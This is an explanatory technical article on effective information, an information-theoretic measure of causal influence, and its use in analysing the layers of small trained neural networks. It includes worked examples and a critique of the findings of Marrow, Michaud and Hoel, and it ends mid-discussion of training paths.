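# Effective information and causal emergence in trained deep neural networks

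## What does effective information measure?

Effective information (EI) measures, in bits, how much the state of one thing determines the state of another. An experimenter sets the first thing to a random state, with every possible state equally likely, and then works out how much the resulting state of the second reveals about that setting. A light switch that always controls its bulb has an EI of 1 bit, and a disconnected switch has an EI of 0. The measure began in neuroscience, and researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, where it measures how much the state of one layer determines the state of the next.

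A deep neural network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. Every connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products (usually together with a constant) and passes the sum through an activation function. Suppose a unit receives activations of 0.5 and 1.0 over connections with weights 2 and −3. With no constant, the sum is −2. The sigmoid, an activation function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into about 0.12. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns it into 0.

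Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the same input normally produces the same output.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, gives the standard examples of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die, which has six equally likely outcomes and an entropy of about 2.59 bits. Loading the die lowers its entropy because some outcomes become easier to guess. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy.

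Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns the value of a second variable:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. If Y is an exact copy of a fair coin toss X, then H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If Y is a separate toss, knowing X does not reduce the entropy of Y, so the mutual information is 0. Mutual information is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

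### Observing a variable and setting it

That symmetry is a sign that mutual information, when calculated from observed data, measures correlation. In an example from The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's blog, swimwear sales in June could predict air conditioner sales in July. Neither drives the other, so giving away swimwear would not increase air conditioner sales.

Records can also miss a real cause. If a light switch is always left up, its bulb is always on. Neither has any entropy, so their mutual information is 0, even though the switch controls the bulb. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) makes the same point about a ring of units that each copy their neighbour. If all the units are in the same state, observation alone reveals no causation in the ring.

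Intervening solves the problem in both cases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation for distinguishing intervention from observation, the do-operator. P(on | up) is the probability that the bulb is on when someone sees the switch up, while P(on | do(up)) is the probability that the bulb is on when someone puts the switch up, whatever position it would otherwise have had. Forcing a variable to a value cuts it off from its usual causes, so any dependence that remains must run from the variable to its effect.

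By convention, EI is calculated by setting a system to each of its n possible states with equal probability, 1/n. Researchers call this a maximum-entropy intervention because a uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares the procedure to a randomised trial, in which chance alone decides who receives which treatment. The advantage is that the result depends only on what follows from each state, not on how often the system enters that state by itself. The drawback is that states the system would never enter by itself count as much as common ones. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that some researchers have criticised the choice. It matters a good deal for trained networks because their layers receive very particular kinds of input.

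### From a transition matrix to a number

The results of all these interventions form a table called the transition matrix. Each row corresponds to one present state and lists the probability of every next state after an experimenter sets the system to that present state, so each row adds up to 1. The average of the rows, called the mean row, is the distribution of next states when the experimenter picks the present state uniformly at random.

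EI is the mutual information between the random setting and its result. In terms of the matrix,

EI = H(mean row) − average of H(row)

An equivalent form shows more directly why this is a measure of causal influence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), measures in bits how far one distribution p departs from another, q, and is 0 when the two are the same. EI is the average divergence of each row from the mean row:

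EI = (1/n) Σ D(row ‖ mean row)

A state contributes nothing to effective information if setting the system to that state produces the same spread of results as setting it at random. It contributes a lot if it produces results that are otherwise rare.

The smallest interesting system has one binary input and one binary output. In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of outputs 0 and 1, in that order.

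| System | Row for input 0 | Row for input 1 | Mean row | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Copy that flips 10% of the time | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Constant output | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 bits |

For the perfect copy, each row has probability 1 on a single outcome, which has probability 0.5 in the mean row, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. For the copy that flips, each row's divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.76 − 0.23, or 0.53 bits. For the constant output, every row equals the mean row, so the divergence is zero.

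A copy that is right nine times in ten keeps barely half of the information, because someone who sees its output doesn't know which one in ten is wrong. That uncertainty removes 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time. At a flip rate of 50%, EI would be zero. At 100%, it would be back at 1 bit, because an output that is always the opposite of the input identifies the input as well as a copy does. EI therefore doesn't measure whether an output is correct or useful. A network layer that scrambled its inputs beyond any practical use would still reach the maximum EI if each input led to its own distinct output.

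The states of a system can contribute unequally to its EI. The same blog describes a bulb that is off 20% of the time when the switch is up and always off when the switch is down. The row for the up position diverges from the mean row by 0.48 bits, and the row for the down position by 0.74 bits. The EI is the average of the two, 0.61 bits.

Writing out the full table becomes impractical as the system grows. Ten binary units have 1,024 joint states, so the matrix of transition probabilities between those states has more than a million entries. The activations in a real layer are continuous, so they have no finite table until someone divides their range into intervals.

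### Determinism and degeneracy

A system can fall short of its maximum in two ways: its states can have unpredictable results, or several of them can have the same result. A little algebra separates the two. The largest entropy that a row over n states can have is log₂ n. Adding and subtracting this quantity in the definition gives

EI = [log₂ n − average of H(row)] − [log₂ n − H(mean row)]

Dividing each bracket by log₂ n turns it into a coefficient between 0 and 1. The first coefficient is the determinism of the matrix, or how surely a given state leads to one particular next state. The second is its degeneracy, or how far different states lead to the same next states. So

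EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

In the doctoral thesis *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, Hoel (2016) derives this split and proves that the determinism coefficient minus the degeneracy coefficient, called effectiveness, also lies between 0 and 1. A matrix can therefore never be more degenerate than it is deterministic. Effectiveness equals 1 only when every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to.

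Two matrices with four states each, A to D, show the two kinds of loss. With four states the maximum is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The first matrix loses information through noise:

| Present state | Next A | Next B | Next C | Next D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| D | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Mean row | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

Each row has an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 2, so determinism is 0.5. The mean row is uniform, so degeneracy is 0. EI is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 bit.

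The second matrix loses information through overlap:

| Present state | Next A | Next B | Next C | Next D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean row | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |

This system's transitions are not random, so its determinism is 1, but it reaches only two of its four states. The mean row has an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 2, so degeneracy is 0.5 and EI is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 bit, as before. In both systems, we can tell from the result only whether the experimenter chose from A and B or from C and D.

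Many systems mix the two. One of Hoel's examples in *When the map is better than the territory* has two states that each lead at random to one of the first three states, and two more that both lead to the fourth. Its determinism is about 0.60 and its degeneracy about 0.10, and its EI is also 1 bit. EI alone therefore isn't enough to tell why a system falls below the maximum, and two systems with the same EI can behave quite differently.

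Hoel intends degeneracy to cover only convergence that is not due to noise, and it is 0 in the noisy matrix even though states A and B lead to the same next states. But the formula measures how unevenly the mean row spreads probability over the next states, and noise can make that row uneven too. The flickering bulb's only flaw is noise, but the bulb ends up off 60% of the time under random switching, so its degeneracy is 0.03 instead of 0. Splitting the loss into determinism and degeneracy is useful, but it does not perfectly separate the causes. Work on network layers also uses "degeneracy" in a different sense, to mean the information that a layer loses because its connections overlap.

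EI also depends on a system's size, through the factor log₂ n. Hoel compares an ordinary switch with a dial that has 256 positions, each giving a different brightness. Both have determinism 1 and degeneracy 0, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits, because the dial can make a difference in more distinct ways. A smaller system can still have higher EI than a larger one if it is sufficiently less noisy or less degenerate.

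### Where the measure came from

*Measuring information integration* (Tononi and Sporns, 2003) introduced EI to study distributed networks such as the brain. To measure the influence of one part of a system, A, on another, B, one replaces A's outputs with independent sources of noise and calculates the mutual information between that noise and B's response. The influence of B on A is measured separately, and the two values generally differ. Tononi and Sporns used their sum to find the division of a network into two parts across which the least EI can pass. They called that amount Φ, or integrated information. In the 2004 paper, Tononi proposed that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness in a system, but calculating EI doesn't depend on that proposal. Comolatti and Hoel note that other researchers later arrived at the same measure independently and named it "causal specificity".

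A decade later, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, applied EI to the effect of a whole system on its own next state, which is the form that uses a square transition matrix. They then compared the EI of the same system described at different levels of detail. In some of their examples, a coarser description had higher EI than the detailed one, a result they called causal emergence.

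The name also refers to an unrelated quantity in deep learning. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, define "effective information in the activations" as the mutual information between the input and the activations after adding random noise to the network's weights, with more noise in the weights that matter less to its performance. This is meant to count only the information the network uses for its task, excluding any that a harmless change to the weights would destroy. Tononi and Sporns's measure keeps the weights fixed and randomises the activations entering a layer, without reference to a task. The two quantities need not change together, so a finding about one doesn't carry over to the other.

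## How is effective information measured in one layer of a network?

A network layer has too many possible states to write out its transition matrix, so researchers have to estimate its EI from samples. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) set one layer to random states, computed the next layer's response, and counted which responses went with which states. They also defined four quantities that relate a layer's EI to its individual connections: sensitivity, degeneracy, EI-parts and feedforward integrated information.

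Their article appeared in the journal *Entropy* in December 2020. A preprint with the same title, by Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), describes the same experiments but leaves out some steps of the method. The same team wrote both, though the first author's surname differs.

### From random activations to bits

The method looks at one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. Call the first layer L1, with n units, and the next one L2, with m units. The definition is

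EI = I(L1; L2) under do(L1 = H^max)

where H^max stands for the maximum-entropy intervention. Every unit in L1 takes a random value, independently of the others, and the mutual information is between the joint state of all the units in L1 and the joint state of all the units in L2. The estimate takes six steps:

1. Divide the range of the activation function into B equal intervals, or bins. A sigmoid has a range of 0 to 1, so with 8 bins each one is 0.125 wide.
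2. Draw a random number for each unit in L1, uniformly from that range.
3. Pass these numbers through the layer's weights and activation function, and record the resulting activations in L2.
4. Replace every activation with the number of its bin. The state of a layer of three units is now a short list such as (3, 0, 7). L1 has B^n possible states and L2 has B^m.
5. Repeat this many times, counting how often each state of L1 occurs together with each state of L2.
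6. Divide the counts by the number of samples to get probabilities, and compute EI = H(L1) + H(L2) − H(L1, L2).

The formula in the last step is another way to write the mutual information H(L2) − H(L2|L1).

Tanh, an activation function shaped like the sigmoid, has a range of −1 to 1. ReLU has no upper limit, so one has to be chosen. The source code of deep-ei, the software Marrow and colleagues released with the paper, sets it to 10.

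These steps use no data set, so the result depends only on the weights, the activation function and the choice of bins. Marrow and colleagues want this because they are studying properties of the network that stay the same whatever inputs it receives. Independence from data does not establish whether uniform noise is a fair test of a layer that never receives such noise in practice.

### A single connection

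The smallest layer has one input unit x, one output unit y and a weight w between them. Suppose that each unit's range of 0 to 1 is divided into 8 bins, and that y = wx, with any value above 1 set to 1.

At w = 1 the output equals the input. Eight equally likely input bins lead to eight different output bins, so EI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At w = 0.5 the output never exceeds 0.5. The first two input bins lead to the first output bin, the next two to the second, and so on. The output uses only four bins, so EI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

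At w = 2, every input above 0.5 gives an output of exactly 1, so half of all samples land in the top output bin. Below 0.5, the weight stretches each input bin across two output bins, so knowing only the input bin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the output bin, even though the connection is deterministic. Inputs above 0.5 leave no uncertainty, so the average over all inputs is 0.5 bits.

| Weight | Output bins in use | H(output) | H(output given input) | EI |
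|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, equally often | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 8, equally often | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 8, with 9/16 of samples in the top one | 2.22 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.72 bits |

In the last row, seven bins have probability 1/16 and one has probability 9/16, so the entropy is 7 × 1/16 × 4 + 9/16 × log₂(16/9) ≈ 1.75 + 0.47 bits.

The deep-ei code discards a sample whose output falls beyond the range instead of counting it in the top bin. At w = 2 it would keep only inputs below 0.5, leaving four equally likely input bins and eight equally likely output bins, for a result of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. This affects ReLU layers but not sigmoid or tanh layers, whose outputs can't leave their range. Discarding samples also departs slightly from the definition, because the remaining inputs are no longer uniform over the whole range.

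Marrow and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for a single connection with real activation functions, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and 30,000 noise samples. For all three functions, EI starts near zero at small weights, rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at a weight of e (about 2.72) for the sigmoid, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh, and 1 for ReLU. They report these values from the numerical curves without deriving them. The ReLU value makes sense from the worked example, where a weight of 1 maps each input bin exactly onto one output bin. The other two values could be exact, or they could be familiar constants that happen to be close to the measured peaks.

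EI is low at both ends of the curve because the sigmoid puts most or all of the outputs in one bin there. With no constant added to the sum, an input between 0 and 1 and a positive weight always give an output of at least 0.5, so outputs fall only in the upper four of the 8 bins. At a weight of 0.5, outputs range from 0.5 to 0.62, all within one bin, so EI is 0. At a weight of e, outputs reach 0.94 and EI is about 1.64 bits. At a weight of 20, even a small input gives an output close to 1, so over 90% of the samples land in the top bin and EI is about 0.37 bits.

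Marrow and colleagues conclude that the most important weights in a network may be the most causally effective ones, not the largest. This is right for a connection on its own, but in a full layer, whether a unit saturates depends on the sum of all its inputs, so a weight of e doesn't necessarily make a connection most informative.

These values depend on the number of bins. With 16 bins, the three EI values in the table become 3, 4 and 2.33 bits. The peak is still at w = 1, which fits the paper's observation that the curves rise and fall in the same way for any number of bins. But the ratios between the values shift a little, although Marrow and colleagues write that ratios will hold as long as the bins stay fixed. The positions of the bin edges also affect EI. At w = 0.75, with 8 bins, half of the input bins straddle an edge between two output bins, and EI is 2.13 bits, hardly more than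 at w = 0.5.

An EI value for a layer is meaningful only alongside the number of bins used to compute it, so comparisons between layers or between moments in training have to keep that number fixed. Some researchers have objected that the mutual information in a deterministic network is always infinite, because a continuous activation can in principle carry unlimited digits and a deterministic connection passes all of them on. Marrow and colleagues answer that EI converges once the number of bins is finite. With a fixed number of bins, it does converge as the number of samples grows. But for the connection with w = 1, EI rises by one bit each time the number of bins doubles, without limit.

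### Sensitivity and degeneracy

Units in real layers receive many inputs at once and combine their effects, which loses information about the individual inputs. For example, two random numbers can't both be recovered from their sum alone. To measure this loss, Marrow and colleagues compare the EI of the whole layer with the information that each connection would transmit if it were the only one in the layer.

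Sensitivity is the total for the separate connections:

Sensitivity = Σ I(i; j) under do(i = H^max), summed over every input unit i and every output unit j

For each input unit i, the experimenter assigns random values to i, holds every other input at 0, and computes the mutual information between i and each output unit. The preprint doesn't mention holding the other inputs at 0, though this matters a good deal.

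The degeneracy of a layer is what remains after subtracting the EI:

Degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

Marrow and colleagues describe a layer's degeneracy as the information lost because connections overlap. It corresponds to the degeneracy of a transition matrix, with sensitivity replacing determinism because an ordinary network has no noise of its own. The analogy is loose, since the degeneracy coefficient of a matrix lies between 0 and 1, while the degeneracy of a layer is measured in bits. Marrow and colleagues also plot each layer's sensitivity against its degeneracy on what they call the causal plane. Layers on the diagonal, where the two values are equal, have an EI of zero.

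Binary units make the arithmetic easy because 0 and 1 serve as the bins. A unit that computes OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are random, the output is 1 three times out of four. The inputs fully determine the output, so EI equals the entropy of the output, which is 0.81 bits. If the second input is held at 0, the output copies the first input, so that connection transmits 1 bit. The second connection also transmits 1 bit when the first input is held at 0, so sensitivity, the sum over both connections, is 2 bits. Degeneracy is 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits.

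One output bit cannot carry 2 bits about its inputs, so part of this degeneracy is unavoidable for any unit with two effective inputs. A layer that narrows from many units to a few will tend to show high degeneracy for this reason alone.

### EI-parts and feedforward integrated information

EI-parts has a formula that looks almost the same as the one for sensitivity:

EI-parts = Σ I(i; j) under do(L1 = H^max), summed over every input unit i and every output unit j

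Sensitivity and EI-parts differ only in which inputs the experimenter sets at random. For sensitivity, one input varies while the others stay at 0. For EI-parts, the experimenter varies all the inputs at once, then measures the relation between one input and one output at a time. The other inputs act as noise and obscure that relation.

For the OR unit, suppose both inputs are random and we look only at the first. If it is 1, the output is certainly 1, but if it is 0, the output depends on the second input and one bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the first input provides 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The second provides the same, so EI-parts is 0.62 bits. The sensitivity of the same connections was 2 bits, more than three times as much.

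Marrow and colleagues then define feedforward integrated information as

φ = EI − EI-parts

For the OR unit, φ is 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 bits. This is the information that the two inputs provide together beyond what each provides by itself. φ is named after the integrated information that Tononi and Sporns calculated, but it doesn't require their search over the ways of dividing a system, which is feasible only for small systems. Unlike φ, the original measure is also normally zero for a network without feedback.

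An XOR unit, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, is the extreme case. When both inputs are random, knowing only one doesn't help predict the output, so EI-parts is 0. The two inputs together determine the output, which is 1 half the time, so EI and φ are both 1 bit. Sensitivity is 2 bits, as for OR, because the output again copies one input when the other stays at 0. A single unit of an ordinary network can't compute XOR, but a few layers can, and units can have milder joint effects of the same kind.

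| Layer | EI | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | EI-parts | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two inputs | 0.81 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| XOR of two inputs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of two inputs | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| One input copied to two outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The bottom two rows are cases in which the paper's descriptions of these quantities don't fit the numbers.

An AND unit outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It is an OR unit with 0 and 1 swapped everywhere, so its EI, EI-parts and φ are the same as for OR. But if one input is held at 0, the output is always 0, so neither connection transmits anything by itself. Sensitivity is therefore 0 and degeneracy is −0.81 bits, which can't be an amount of information lost through overlap. Degeneracy is negative because 0 is an arbitrary resting value that lets the other input affect the output in an OR unit but not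 in an AND unit.

The same thing can happen in a sigmoid layer. For example, a unit might have no constant, two incoming weights of 0.5 and 8 bins. Neither input can move the output out of its bin while the other stays at 0, so sensitivity is 0. Together they can, and the layer has an EI of about 0.87 bits and a degeneracy of −0.87 bits. Finer bins would shrink the effect. Sensitivity also measures something different in sigmoid and tanh layers, because an input held at 0 is at the bottom of the sigmoid range but in the middle of the tanh range.

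Marrow and colleagues read a positive φ (the last row of the table) as a sign that a layer's joint effects are mostly informative, and a negative φ as a sign that they are mostly noisy. The preprint notes that φ can be negative but doesn't offer this interpretation. However, a layer in which two outputs copy a single input has no noise and no joint effects, and its φ is −1 bit because EI counts the copied bit once and EI-parts counts it twice. The paper also states that EI and EI-parts are equal if every unit receives only one connection. The copying layer meets that condition, but its EI and EI-parts differ, so the rule must also require that each connection come from a different input.

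In a dense layer, where every input connects to every output, inputs that matter only in combination raise φ, and outputs that repeat the same information lower it. A φ near zero could mean that neither effect occurs or that the two cancel.

### How many samples it takes

The estimate is accurate only if there are enough samples of each possible state for the counts to approximate probabilities. Six units with 8 bins each have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, so ten million samples average about 38 per state. A seventh unit would multiply the number of states by 8, and ten units would have about a billion.

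Marrow and colleagues tested convergence on layers from 2 inputs and 2 outputs up to 6 inputs and 6 outputs, with 8 bins. As the number of samples grew, the estimated EI rose, then fell, and levelled off by 10⁷ samples. The estimate grows at first because nearly every sample is in a state that hasn't come up before. If every input state and every output state were new, 1,000 samples would give an estimate of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whatever the weights were. Later the output states begin to repeat, but most input states have still come up only once. An input state with a single sample looks as though it always leads to the same output, so the estimate is too high until the input states repeat as well.

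This upward error is a general problem with computing mutual information from counts. *Estimating the Mutual Information between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* notes that even independent variables tend to appear correlated when there are about as many samples as joint states.

The need for many samples limited which networks Marrow and colleagues could study. For one task, they used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and removed the digits 5 to 9, so that the last layer needed only five units. Without these changes, measuring EI accurately would have taken too much computation. They used 10⁷ samples for every layer and state that this was enough in their networks.

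The EI values for the first layer of the MNIST network are probably too high, by an amount that could change as the weights change. The layer has 25 inputs, and the published convergence curves stop at 6. With 8 bins, 25 inputs have about 4 × 10²² joint states, so ten million samples will practically never hit the same one twice. Even with 2 bins there would be about 34 million states. If no input state repeats, the calculation treats the output as fully determined by the input bins, and the result is the entropy of the output. In the worked example with w = 2, half a bit of the output's entropy came from the width of the input bins, and this calculation would not subtract it. The other layers have at most six inputs, and this problem doesn't affect them.

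EI-parts takes far less computation than the full EI. It needs one table of B² entries for each pair of an input and an output. For a layer with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and 8 bins, that makes 36 tables with 2,304 entries in total, whereas the full EI has about 69 billion possible combinations of input state and output state. Marrow and colleagues tested EI-parts on a much larger layer, with 30 inputs and 30 outputs, using up to 10⁸ samples. Once there were enough bins, it settled at about the same value however many they used. EI itself doesn't settle like this, as the single connection showed. EI-parts does because the other 29 inputs blur the relation between any one input and any one output, so beyond a certain point finer bins add no information.

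More bins did require more samples. With 256 bins, convergence sometimes took millions. A standard result explains why. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that the average error in an estimate from N samples is approximately

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2N

where r and s are the numbers of bins of the two variables. The error is always upward, and the formula gives it in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. For one pair of units with 256 bins and a million samples, it comes to about 0.05 bits. A layer with 30 inputs and 30 outputs has 900 pairs, and the errors add up to about 42 bits. That is an upper figure, because it assumes that the noise reaches every bin, and a real layer's outputs occupy only part of their range. With 8 bins the total would be about 0.03 bits.

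Marrow and colleagues had two ways to decide when EI-parts had converged. One was to keep doubling the number of samples until they expected another doubling to change the value by less than 5%. The other, for larger layers, was to compute EI-parts at 100,000 samples, 200,000 and so on up to 2 million, fit the curve

EI-parts(s) = A/s^α + C

to the results, and read off its value at 10¹⁵ samples. Here s is the number of samples, A and α describe how fast the error shrinks, and C is the value the curve approaches. They report that the extrapolation gives accurate values in practice. The formula for the error supports their choice of curve, because it has the same shape with α = 1.

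Neither shortcut is safe for the full EI, because its estimate rises before it falls as samples are added. The deep-ei code has an automatic rule for EI, which stops once doubling the samples changes the estimate by less than 0.05 bits. The estimate also changes very little near its peak, so the rule could stop there and return a value that is much too high. Marrow and colleagues avoided this in their training experiments by fixing the number of samples at 10⁷.

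Degeneracy is sensitivity minus EI, so both must be measured with the same bins as well as the same number of samples. The deep-ei documentation warns against letting the software fit the bins to the range of each unit's outputs, because that range is different when one input is random than when all of them are.

### A cheaper version that uses only the weights

Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, had already defined a form of EI that needs no sampling. It applies to any network of nodes joined by weighted links, such as a power grid or a network of airline routes. They divide the weights of each node's outgoing links by their total and treat the results as the probabilities of a random walker's next step from that node. This gives a transition matrix with one row for each node, and EI follows from the usual formula. Starting the walker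 on a randomly chosen node replaces the maximum-entropy intervention.

The calculation takes little enough compute that Klein and Hoel could analyse 84 real networks, some with tens of thousands of nodes. torch-foresight (2019), a software package by Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the *Entropy* paper, applies the same calculation to neural networks. It reads the weights of each layer, normalises the outgoing weights of each unit, and computes EI from them. The package's documentation gives two versions of the formula with opposite signs. The code computes the correct one, the entropy of the mean row minus the average entropy of the rows. The package also uses the word "determinism" for the average entropy of the rows, which is higher when the network is less deterministic.

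The result can differ greatly from the EI that Marrow and colleagues measure, because the calculation ignores much of what a layer does. The torch-foresight code leaves out the activation functions and the constants that units add to their sums. Negative weights can't be probabilities, so by default the code replaces them with zero, and a connection that strongly suppresses the next unit counts the same as no connection. Another setting uses the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, but it gives some probability even to a connection with a weight of zero.

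Under the default setting, normalising the weights also removes their overall size. Consider a layer with two inputs, each with a positive connection to its own output and no other connections. A walker starting at either input always reaches that input's own output, so the graph version gives an EI of 1 bit whatever the weights are. With noise, sigmoid units and 8 bins, the same layer has an EI of 0 if both weights are 0.5, about 3.3 bits if they are e, and about 0.7 bits if they are 20. The graph version therefore does not show the rise and fall of EI with weight, which is the main thing the noise method shows about a single connection.

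The walker can also be in only one place at a time, while all the units of a layer are active together. In any layer with two inputs, one output and positive weights, both rows of the matrix are the same, so the graph version gives an EI of 0. The OR unit has this form, but its EI is 0.81 bits. Klein and Hoel limit the causal reading of their measure to networks whose links represent real dynamics, interactions or couplings. In other networks, they write, EI describes only the behaviour of hypothetical random walkers. The weights of a neural network do represent real interactions, but a unit sends its activation along all its connections at once instead of choosing one at random, so the graph version is best read as a summary of how the weights are spread out.

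## How does effective information change during training?

In the small networks that Marrow and colleagues trained, EI changed most while the networks were learning fastest and levelled off once they had fitted their data. The researchers also traced each layer's path across the causal plane and suggested that these paths may help explain generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs outside its training data. The experiments describe a few tiny networks well, but they don't test this suggestion, and several of the patterns could have simpler causes.

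### The networks and the tasks

Marrow and colleagues used two standard classification tasks. In Iris, the network uses four measurements of a flower to identify which of three species it belongs to. In the reduced version of MNIST, it distinguishes the digits 0 to 4.

| | Iris | Reduced MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | 4-5-5-3 | 25-6-6-6-5 |
| Number of weights | 60 | 252 |
| Examples per weight update | 10 | 50 |
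| Passes through the training data (epochs) | 4,000 | 500 |
| Runs, each from new random weights | 3 | 3 |

The article's text describes the MNIST network as 25-6-6-5, but its plots label it 25-6-6-6-5 and show EI for four sets of connections, so 25-6-6-6-5 is probably right.

All these networks had sigmoid units and no added constants (biases). The loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, was the mean squared error. Training used plain gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step at each update in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, was 0.01. The starting weights were random numbers between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer, and none was larger than 0.5 in size. Marrow and colleagues also trained the same architectures with tanh and ReLU units.

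### EI and the loss curve

On both tasks, EI changed most while the loss was falling fastest. Later, while the networks were overfitting (improving on the training examples but not on separate test examples), EI stayed roughly flat in every layer. The tanh and ReLU networks behaved in broadly the same way, though their curves differed in detail.

Marrow and colleagues describe the match between EI and the loss as a qualitative observation. They compared the curves by eye and report no correlation or statistical test. A test would probably confirm the match, but the match could mean very little because of how gradient descent works. If g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate, one small update changes the weights by −ηg and the loss by about −η|g|². A steep fall in the loss therefore requires a large gradient, which also moves the weights a long way. EI depends only on the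 weights once the activation function and the bins are fixed. So do many simpler quantities, such as the average size of the weights, and we expect most of them to change fastest when the loss falls fastest. Marrow and colleagues did not compare EI with a simple quantity of this kind, which would be necessary to show that EI provides additional information.

Marrow and colleagues take the flat stretch in EI during overfitting as a sign that the causal structure had settled once the network fitted its task. But the gap between training and test performance grows during overfitting, so if EI stays flat then, it isn't tracking generalisation within a run.

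An earlier measurement found a different pattern in a network with no hidden layers. It appears in the documentation of torch-foresight, the package that computes EI from the weights alone. EI grew quickly during the early drop in the loss, then decayed and levelled off, and finally rose slowly as the network overfitted. The documentation suggests that EI might therefore mark a transition from generalisation to overfitting. The two results disagree about the period of training that matters most for generalisation, though they aren't directly comparable because the formula and the architecture both differ.

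### How to read a path on the causal plane

Marrow and colleagues use "nullcline" for the diagonal of the causal plane, where sensitivity equals degeneracy and EI is zero. As training moves a layer around the plane, its EI rises if sensitivity increases more than degeneracy and falls if degeneracy increases more. A layer that moves parallel to the nullcline keeps the same EI because greater overlap cancels any gain in what its individual connections transmit.

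A single sigmoid unit with two inputs shows what a path looks like. Suppose that both weights are equal, that there are 8 bins, and that the weights grow together:

| Both weights | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 2.72 | 3.28 | 2.34 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 0.11 |

As the weight increases from 0.5 to 1, sensitivity rises by 1.89 bits and degeneracy by 1.51, so EI rises. From 1 to 2.72, sensitivity rises by 1.39 bits and degeneracy by 1.70, so EI falls even though each connection on its own transmits more. By a weight of 10, the unit is saturated for nearly all inputs, and the path has turned back towards the origin.

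Marrow and colleagues found that in many of their runs, particularly in hidden and output layers, sensitivity increased first, which raised EI, and degeneracy increased later, which lowered it. They present this as evidence that a network's causal structure shifts in stages to match its task. But the unit in the table goes through the same stages without a task or data, only because its weights grow from a small starting value.

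Their networks also started with small weights. With 8 bins, the number they used to test convergence, every layer would begin with a sensitivity of exactly zero, so sensitivity could only rise. Finer bins would give a starting value above zero, but still far below the peak. Marrow and colleagues did compute EI for layers with starting weights up to five times larger, but only to check how many samples the estimate needs. Training networks from those larger weights would show whether the two stages come from learning or from the small starting weights.

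### What the paths showed

The layers of the MNIST networks moved further across the plane than those of the Iris networks, and spread further apart. The Iris layers mostly moved along the nullcline. Marrow and colleagues call this spreading differentiation, and attribute the contrast to the tasks. The Iris task has four input dimensions and three classes that straight boundaries can mostly separate. Classifying digits is harder, so they argue that training has to shape the network more closely to the data.

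I would put much of the difference down to size.

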